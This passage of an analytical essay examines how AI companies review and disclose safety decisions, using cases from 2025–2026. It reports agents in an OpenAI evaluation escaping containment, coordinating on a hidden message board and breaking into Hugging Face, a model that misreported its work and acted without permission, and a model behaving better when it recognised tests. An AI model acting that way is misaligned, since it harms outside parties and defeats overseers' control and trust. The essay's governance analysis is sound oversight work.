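The label a company gives a release can affect how much evidence it has to produce. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card, the document that summarises its safety tests, about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch at the time that the first release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model for safety. That may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell from it who approved the release or what the testers advised.

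A watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied, and that a passage in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The dispute is hard to judge from outside because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it and published the interpretation along with the model. A reviewer who read the rule more strictly would have had to persuade the company before the launch.

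Both cases resemble the Boeing engineers' worry about calling their software a new function. The Bing test in India is similar, because although it was called a test, it gave the public an unreviewed model.

### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents mostly ran on a research model that the company did not intend to release, so the model was not due for a pre-launch review.

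Almost everything known about the decisions comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August 2026: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | No decision disclosed |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to the evaluation and found that its agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
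| 5–6 July | Responders to an outage found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and restricted access to it |
| 7 July | Leaders handling the incident did not understand the message board or its significance | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No decision, because OpenAI did not yet know |
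| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

By the time the leaders were dealing with the outage, employees had seen the agents' message board twice, most recently eight days earlier. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anybody hid it. As with the 737 MAX, knowledge was split between groups, and the people deciding whether to resume did not have all of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the technical report described warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". The late-May sighting looks more like a missed sign, while the advice of 27 June was a failure to act.

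That advice is easier to understand given that the evaluation tested whether agents could exploit software. It was bound to produce some suspicious activity, and a tired responder could reasonably have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. People who review dangerous tests will probably face this problem often.

OpenAI has not published who approved running the evaluation with fewer safeguards, who could have overruled the on-call staff, or who approved the restart on 7 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocacy organisations, points out that outsiders also don't know whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The company may have just left names out of a technical document. But its remedies include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it",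 so these points were probably unclear to some of the people involved in July.

As another remedy, OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody had found enough reason to stop it. The new rule would have stopped it by default. This suits on-call staff, who often have to decide before they understand what they are looking at.

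The company also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors were not running on this evaluation. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert had already reached people on 27 June, and they let the evaluation run.

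OpenAI does not seem to have decided how much blame to accept. In the blog post it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report says they "could have".

### Pausing and restarting training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff collected more evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI also blocked models from running code or using internet-capable tools in the research clusters until staff had assessed each kind of work. It acknowledged significant costs and delays, and estimated that the additional monitoring alone would add 20% to the computing needed to run the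 monitored models.

These are company statements, but what OpenAI gave up makes them more credible, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have given up less. In them, OpenAI does not say who proposed the pause. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Andrew Freedman, of the non-profit Fathom, gave another reason in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, saying that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the safety staff had some real authority over the decision, but it came from their ability to resign rather than from the advisory group's formal role.

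A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had taken the opposite position, saying that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The companies had different models and different incidents, so both may have been right. Anthropic later announced its own pauses, in November.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. Its new version of the Preparedness Framework was still unfinished, as Not For Private Gain noted, so there was no published standard to check the restart against. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, has argued that what matters is whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not how long the delay lasts. On that view ten days might be enough, but judging that requires knowing what the standard was.

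In September the company paused training on its most capable models again. An agent had found a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi. The consequences seem to have been minor compared with July's, but the escape suggests that whoever approved resuming training after August had overestimated the new restrictions.

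Under the safety-case proposal that OpenAI published that month, as thezvi summarises it, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a frontier training run, and staff would record dissenting views beforehand. It is unclear whether the same three people approve the far more numerous research tasks that now pass through Control Room. The record of dissent may be the most useful part for a board. If the company had kept one in the summer, a later inquiry could have checked whether anybody objected to the restart on 7 July. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers, so that one level of management does not hold all the vetoes.

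### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have replaced a model less than a month old. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the reasons to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. The new model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it does what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

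Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, so they had evidently looked for problems. The leadership did not ignore the concerns, so this case does not match the earlier example of a chief executive who ships every model whatever the reviewers find.

This case doesn't show that the reviewers could have stopped a model the leadership wanted to release. Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads users about its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so even a company with no safety team might have held it back. OpenAI also planned to train the same underlying model further, so it lost some time but kept most of its investment.

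A rough calculation shows how little an outsider can learn from this case. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's reviewers can block a release against the leadership's wishes and that they can only advise. Suppose also that reviewers who can block would stop a model like this one 90% of the time, and that a commercially minded leadership would stop it 70% of the time on advice alone. Learning that OpenAI has shelved the model should then raise the outsider's probability that the reviewers can block from 50% to about 56%. If the model had been one that customers would love but that could help a terrorist, the leadership might have stopped it only 20% of the time on advice alone, and shelving it would have raised the probability to about 82%. The percentages are invented, but with any reasonable ones, an outsider would learn more from cases where safety and sales conflict.

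The Astra decision is somewhat more impressive because OpenAI gave up an upgrade at a time when, in thezvi's opinion, Anthropic had the best model on the market. But the decision came just after the second training pause, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing, and the same test results might have led to a different decision without that recent pause.

### California's lawsuit

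On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. He alleges that the company's conduct was a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address it (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

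The central allegation concerns what OpenAI knew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports his claim that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company underestimated the model. Both accounts could be true of different people, since staff saw the agents misbehaving in May and June and the leaders responsible say they did not understand it. Courts often treat what employees learn through their work as known to the company. If this court does so, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the news never reached its leaders, and other companies would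 have a strong reason to make sure such news reaches theirs.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, not that there had been 80 attacks on other companies. A high count may reflect well on the company's detection, because a laboratory that never looked would have reported none, but it also makes the July attack harder to describe as an isolated accident.

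The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently.

The documents that the case makes public could matter more than the penalties. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, some of them presumably covered by the subpoena it served in September (according to the Los Angeles Times) or October (according to IBTimes UK). Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the public may learn who approved the evaluation and its restart. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit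 whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee, is one of the defendants, so the committee's records could come out too.

### Which decisions outsiders hear about

Laid side by side, the cases have a striking gap where the reviewers' advice should be.

| Case | What reviewers recommended | Who decided | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Nothing, as they had not reviewed it | Microsoft | Company statement and sworn testimony |
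| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Unknown | Disputed | Sworn testimony and press accounts |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown; a lawsuit alleges Altman | Anonymous sources, company statement and allegation |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some testers voiced unease | OpenAI, no person named | Company statement |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Outside testers advised against deploying an early version | The chief executive and the RSO, under the policy | Company statement |
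| Hugging Face evaluation, 2026 | On-call staff advised that it could continue | OpenAI, no person named | Company statement |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI, no person named | Company statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers raised concerns; any recommendation is unpublished | OpenAI, no person named | Company statement to the press |

None of these cases clearly shows a chief executive releasing a model after an internal reviewer recommended stopping it. The list contains only decisions that somebody had a reason to make public, so it would be a mistake to infer that this never happens, or to infer from the number of failures that reviews usually fail.

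Failures become public because users notice them, victims report them and unhappy employees talk. When a safety lead quietly persuades the chief executive to wait a month, outsiders can't see it, and those involved have little reason to mention it. Suppose reviewers object to ten launches, and the leadership accepts nine objections and overrules one. If overruled objections leak half the time and accepted ones leak one time in twenty, the public will hear of about as many overruled objections as accepted ones, and may think the reviewers lose half their arguments.

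Announcements distort the picture in the other direction. If the same company publicised all nine accepted objections, outsiders would hear of about eighteen accepted objections for every overruled one. Companies have reasons to announce restraint when regulators are watching or when they are trying to keep their researchers. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public when they set out their opposing positions in August. Even a genuine pause, when announced, can mislead outsiders about how the company usually decides.

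The best evidence of quiet restraint came out in court. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk case in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed twice, and that its requests for more information had led to a delay many other times. He said the committee had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreements behind OpenAI's 2025 restructuring let the committee halt a release, so the leadership had good reason to take its requests seriously. Kolter may have described his own committee's work favorably, but he was under oath, and the company had not publicized these delays. They suggest that at least some oversight above the chief executive works, and that outsiders would not have known about it without Musk's lawsuit.

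In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, what concerned it, or whether OpenAI's own reviewers raised the concern first. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in its first annual report on its mission when and how the committee has used its powers. Even a count without details would help if it included the launches the committee did not delay, because two formal delays in five launches would mean something very different from two in fifty.

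## What safety staff report about their incentives

Company announcements rarely include what the reviewers advised, but some people who do this kind of work have described it. Academic researchers interviewed ethics staff and engineers at technology companies for several studies published between 2021 and 2023. Since 2024, former employees of the leading AI companies have published personal accounts. The researchers asked many people similar questions, though mostly about problems such as unfairness and surveillance. The former employees worked at the companies most relevant here, but each chose what to include.

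### Interview studies from 2021 to 2023

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked on making machine learning fairer and more accountable. Many said their organisation acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Often no team was clearly responsible for the work. A company could also promise fairness in its mission statement but reward its teams for something else.

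Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of whom were responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The interviewees described three obstacles. Their companies organised work around launches, so ethical concerns competed with deadlines. Managers set numerical goals, and work on ethics is hard to measure. The workers also had little formal power and relied on relationships to persuade people, but frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. Ali and colleagues concluded that raising a problem carried considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

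*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports on the ethical concerns of software engineers more generally, based on a survey of 115 people and interviews with 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Most could easily name a problem but lacked the power to fix it, and some held back because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

These findings fit Holmström and Milgrom's argument about rewarding what is easy to measure. But all the participants had agreed to talk, and people with a grievance may be more willing to do so. None of the studies counted how many objections succeeded. Unlike many of these interviewees, a safety researcher at a leading AI company in 2026 has a recognised job, scarce skills and probably a large shareholding. Such a researcher may worry less about losing a salary and more about losing shares.

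There seems to be no comparable study of safety reviewers at the leading AI companies from 2025 or 2026. Journalists have done more interviews than any of the academics. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. That many sources can establish that an event happened but not how common it was, because reporters look for people who know about particular events and don't ask everyone the same questions.

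### Too little time and computing power

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

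OpenAI had promised this team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. A numerical promise is easier to check than a complaint about culture, although outsiders would still need the company's records. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

Leike's team did research and did not approve releases, but a review team short of computing power would have to test less thoroughly, even if nobody told it to.

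David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. That averages one launch every three and a half months over his time there.

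Robinson objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He told NPR, in an interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that this had worked well for chatbots but was inadequate for agents that act in the world. He wanted safeguards like those at an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. In the essay, as quoted by People Matters, he asked for "careful, time-consuming planning", which would mean fewer launches or many more reviewers.

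He also explained why he did not stay and argue. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have fought for fundamental change from inside, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. If he is right, a launch schedule can weaken objections even when no one rejects them, because staff always have another report to finish.

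OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also quotes the company as saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI did both in 2026, so this is a fair reply to the claim that it never slows down. It is a weaker reply to Robinson, because the training pauses followed incidents and he wanted enough care beforehand to make them unlikely.

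His job put him in a good position to judge whether the people writing safety reports had enough time. It gave him less inside knowledge of whether a future system will escape human control, the danger he told NPR he worried about most. In that interview, he did not mention pay or describe any objection that his managers had overruled.

Other staff who resigned have disclosed even less about the work. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. His letter is a sincere account of strain from someone who knew the company well, but it doesn't show whether the pressure came from a manager, a deadline or his own ambition.

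### An objection that got no answer

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company on 9 June 2026, recalls objecting to a military contract, rather than to the safety of a model. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that would restrict the use of Google's AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent it to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff did a first review, and the senior staff never replied.

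A few weeks later, Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. Turner learned of it from a group chat, and he says the company never announced it internally. Nobody had told him his proposal was wrong, so he had no decision to appeal.

Over lunch, Turner also urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign if the company signed the contract. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal and guesses that he never made the threat, though Dean may have argued in private and lost. This is only Turner's side of the story, and he had not been asked to review the contract, so a safety team has a stronger claim to an answer than he did. But a company that promises only to consider its reviewers' advice could treat them the same way. An overseer who wants reviewers to keep looking for problems should at least have to reply to them in writing.

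### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. On 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

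The researchers deny misconduct, and each gives a different story of what led to the dismissal.

Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted by Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' open letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had support from board members and executives.

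Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes them denying that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. They gave no further details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. A company may have good reasons for this, including fairness to the people it dismissed, but outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts without those details.

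The dismissals can affect other reviewers whichever account of them is true. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal a week earlier, and no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts. Its three authors had an interest in making that claim, but an employee who doesn't know what the rules allow will probably avoid even some permitted conversations. OpenAI could reduce that fear, without discussing anyone's case, by publishing the rules for talking to outside assessors and naming someone who can approve a conversation in advance.

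### What shares do to a reviewer's judgement

Employees of AI companies typically receive part of their pay in shares, which they earn in instalments over several years. Shares do not always make a reviewer favour release, because an accident can lower the share price.

Suppose a reviewer holds shares worth $2 million. Delaying a model would cut their value by 1%, or $20,000, and a serious accident would cut it by half, or $1 million. If the delay would prevent the accident, a reviewer who thought only about the shares would want to wait whenever the risk was above 2%. That threshold depends on how far an accident would move the share price, and it is the same for a holding of any size because both losses grow in proportion. If the harm fell mainly on strangers and the shares dropped by only 10%, the reviewer would accept any risk up to 10%.

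Incentives also depend on when staff sell their shares. An employee who plans to sell next month would lose money from a delay now but not from an accident next year. Once the shares are sold, the employee can object, and resign if nobody listens, without risking that money.

Unvested shares work differently because an employee must keep the job to receive them. If a reviewer has $1 million in unvested shares and believes that objecting would raise the chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the expected cost of objecting is $50,000, which is more than the delay itself would cost in the example. A reviewer who could easily get similar terms from a competitor would lose much less.

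Little is public about how many shares individual reviewers hold, or whether their bonuses depend on launches. Anthropic has given its most important reviewing post to people with large stakes in the company. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, would take over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A co-founder is hard to intimidate and knows the company well, but he has the same kind of financial interest as the chief executive whose decisions he must co-sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens the motive of personal gain, though the co-founders may still want the shares to rise so that they have more to give.

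### Promises not to criticise

Shares also gave OpenAI leverage over people who had left. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign, and estimated that the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises, and it released those who had signed.

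A threat that the company never carried out could still keep people quiet, because nobody who signed could know that it was empty. It also weakened reviewers who had not yet left. A safety lead who can credibly threaten to resign and explain why has some power over a chief executive, but the promise to stay quiet left them able to threaten only the resignation.

Agreements of this kind may also help reviewers learn more, because executives speak more openly in front of people who can't repeat what they hear. Ordinary confidentiality rules preserve most of this benefit because they cover secrets without forbidding criticism, but they can also be too broad. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind complained in a public letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers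 saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. Secrecy may explain the lack of detail, which left readers with nothing to check.

### Colleagues who want different things

Reviewers need engineers to explain how a model works, give them access and fix the problems they find, but they may also have to delay those engineers' work. When a reviewer's objection holds up a launch, the reviewer loses some of the engineers' goodwill. A reviewer may therefore hold back an objection to keep that goodwill for a more serious case. This can be sensible, but a reviewer who does it every time will approve everything.

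Safety colleagues, by contrast, can create pressure against approval. On a team where people publicly put the chance of human extinction above 10%, a reviewer who quickly clears a model may seem careless to colleagues who could influence their next job. Pressure for or against approval can arise without a manager applying it. The published accounts don't show which is stronger, and the answer probably differs between a reviewer who sits with the product engineers and one who sits with other safety researchers.

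### Going around the chain of command

An employee whose manager won't pass a concern on can try an anonymous channel, the board or a public authority. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic's policy lets staff bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anonymity protects people best when many could have sent the report. In the hypothetical case of the two-day test, only two evaluators knew about the crashed runs, so their manager could easily have guessed who reported them. A company can increase the number of possible senders by letting more people read the test logs, since any of them could then report a missing run.

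Going to the board also carries risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he shared a memo with directors about the company's weak protection against spies after a major security incident. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he says human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Balesni, by the researchers' account, lost his job despite having support from board members. Directors may be glad to hear from staff, but they can't promise much protection unless they follow what happens to those people afterwards.

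California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these routes a legal right for employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

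The law protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A tester who only suspects that another week would have changed the result might not qualify. Someone who finds that the company skipped a step in its published safety framework has a stronger claim to protection, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Employees can therefore safely report more when their company's rules are more precise.

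The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside assessors such as METR. Other laws may sometimes protect conversations with them, but a reviewer would need a lawyer to find out whether they do.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month on any investigation, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. Under this rule, a company could not leave a covered employee's qualifying concern unanswered, as happened with Turner. But if a launch is a week away, the quarterly update may come too late, and the company still decides what to do about the report.

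If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule helps employees most when the company gives vague reasons, and less when the employee did break a rule, as many people do in a busy job, because the company can then cite the violation.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

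People who resign in protest are probably unhappier than those who stay, and those who write about resigning have to give a reason, so their accounts may not represent safety staff as a whole. But Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. They did not all leave for the same reason. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said OpenAI's leaders had supported safety research and that he was not leaving for lack of support.

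Staff who stay may do so because the company listens to them, because they hope it will, or because their shares have not yet vested, and outsiders cannot tell which from their silence. Every signatory of the 2024 letter who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Axios reported employees' doubts about unreleased models, and those employees were also anonymous. Korbak's post in September was a rare case of a current employee criticising the company under his own name. His dismissal, whatever the reason for it, will make such criticism rarer.

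Former staff have given fairly credible evidence of pressure on time and computing power, since several described it independently and a launch schedule would be expected to cause it. They have given much less evidence that managers overrule safety objections, and almost none that pay changed anyone's advice. The evidence may be lacking because such things seldom happen, because the people involved signed agreements that restrict what they can say, or because reviewers don't notice when their judgement has shifted, as with the advisers Moore and colleagues studied.

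Boeing's 2016 survey came closer to an answer because it covered employees who were still acting for the FAA, including those with no complaint. An AI company could ask its reviewers every year how many objections they had raised, how many they had decided not to raise, and what happened to each. The replies would have to go to someone outside the chain of approval, or the reviewers would answer as cautiously as they do at work.

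## Second reviews by internal auditors and outside assessors

An annual survey of reviewers is useful only if someone outside their chain of command reads the answers and can check them. Banks give this kind of work to internal auditors, and AI companies have begun to invite outside assessors too. The auditors and assessors do second reviews, in which they check an assessment someone else made.

How much a second review adds depends on what the reviewers examine. Suppose a safety team misses 40% of serious flaws. An equally good second team working independently would miss 40% of those, so 16% of flaws would get past both. If the second team only rereads the original results, it can't find flaws that the original tests never touched. If those make up half of the missed flaws, 28% get past both teams. If the original team also tests less because it knows someone will check, and now misses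 60%, then 42% get past both, slightly more than one careful team would miss. These figures are invented, but the last result is a real danger, since Garfagnini and colleagues found the same drop in effort in their model of two voters.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by AI companies, draws a similar distinction. Confirmatory assessments examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while robustness assessments apply independent methods. Confirmatory assessments are cheaper and need less access, but they depend more on what the original team wrote down.

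### Internal audit and the three lines

Many companies organise their checks according to the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The staff who make and sell a product take the risks and manage them day to day. Specialists in risk or compliance monitor those staff and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board. Under the profession's standards, the board has a say in the head auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, so an annoyed chief executive can't easily remove the head auditor.

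At an AI company, the researchers who train a model and the teams that launch it take the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversee them. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) that dividing the work this way would reveal risks that nobody had been responsible for. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he proposed adding auditors who answer to the board. They could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and take reports from staff who don't trust their managers.

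In the invented case of the two-day test, an auditor could have compared the evaluators' report with the log of runs, seen that a batch was missing, and asked why. The auditor could also have told the board that "threshold not reached" was based on two days of work. Neither task requires expertise in cyberattacks, but judging whether better tools would have changed the result does, and few internal auditors have that expertise.

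Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Banks provide a more discouraging precedent. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three-lines system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

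The line between overseeing risk and taking it could also blur at AI companies. OpenAI gave responsibility for biological and cyber risk to senior staff within existing teams, so people who oversee risk work alongside people who take it. This strengthens the case for auditors who belong to neither group.

### Ethics boards: who appoints, who pays and whether decisions bind

A company can also set up a standing committee of outsiders, often called an ethics board. Two early ones failed. Google closed its outside advisory council on AI in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over two of the members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years before nine of its eleven members resigned because the company had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

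Axon's board could only advise. It had two official meetings a year, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With so little pay and so few meetings, they probably didn't know much about the company, but outsiders could at least tell from their resignations that something had gone wrong. Members of an internal committee would know more but would find it harder to resign so publicly.

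Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, has much firmer protection. Meta funds the board through a trust that it paid into several years in advance, so it can't punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next budget. Members serve three-year terms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), board members Yoshino and Lemos recommend similar terms for AI companies, including funding the company cannot take back, dismissal only for cause, and published decisions. They report that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the board's own count. The members have an interest in their board looking successful, and a company may adopt only the cheap recommendations.

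Ruling on a Facebook post is also easier than approving a model. The board can read the whole post, and Meta can still restore or remove it if the board rules late or wrongly. An ethics board at an AI company would see only what staff gave it, and some releases can't be reversed.

Whether a reviewer's decision binds a company depends partly on the legal form of the reviewer's authority. If a company breaks a contract in which it promised to obey its ethics board, a court will usually award compensation rather than reverse the company's decision. Rights attached to shares are easier to enforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares that let it elect directors, and its appointees now form a majority of the board. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve for only one year, and that shareholders keep little-understood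 powers to override it. The trust's power is also indirect, since it chooses directors but does not approve models itself.

### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would secretly act against people's intentions in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's safety arguments.

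Both reviews accepted the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument for it. The stress-testing team could draw on everything its members knew as employees, though they were judging the work of close colleagues. METR was more independent and saw an unredacted version of the report. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk, but worried that the model had recognised some tests as tests and behaved better in them.

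Published disagreement of this kind helps a board's directors see which steps of an argument two informed readers found weak. But the 2025 reviews did not decide whether Anthropic could release anything, because Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May. The main change was to procedure. Anthropic had treated the report as practice, and in 2026 it added regular Risk Reports to its policy, with outside review in some cases.

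### A review with a count of what changed

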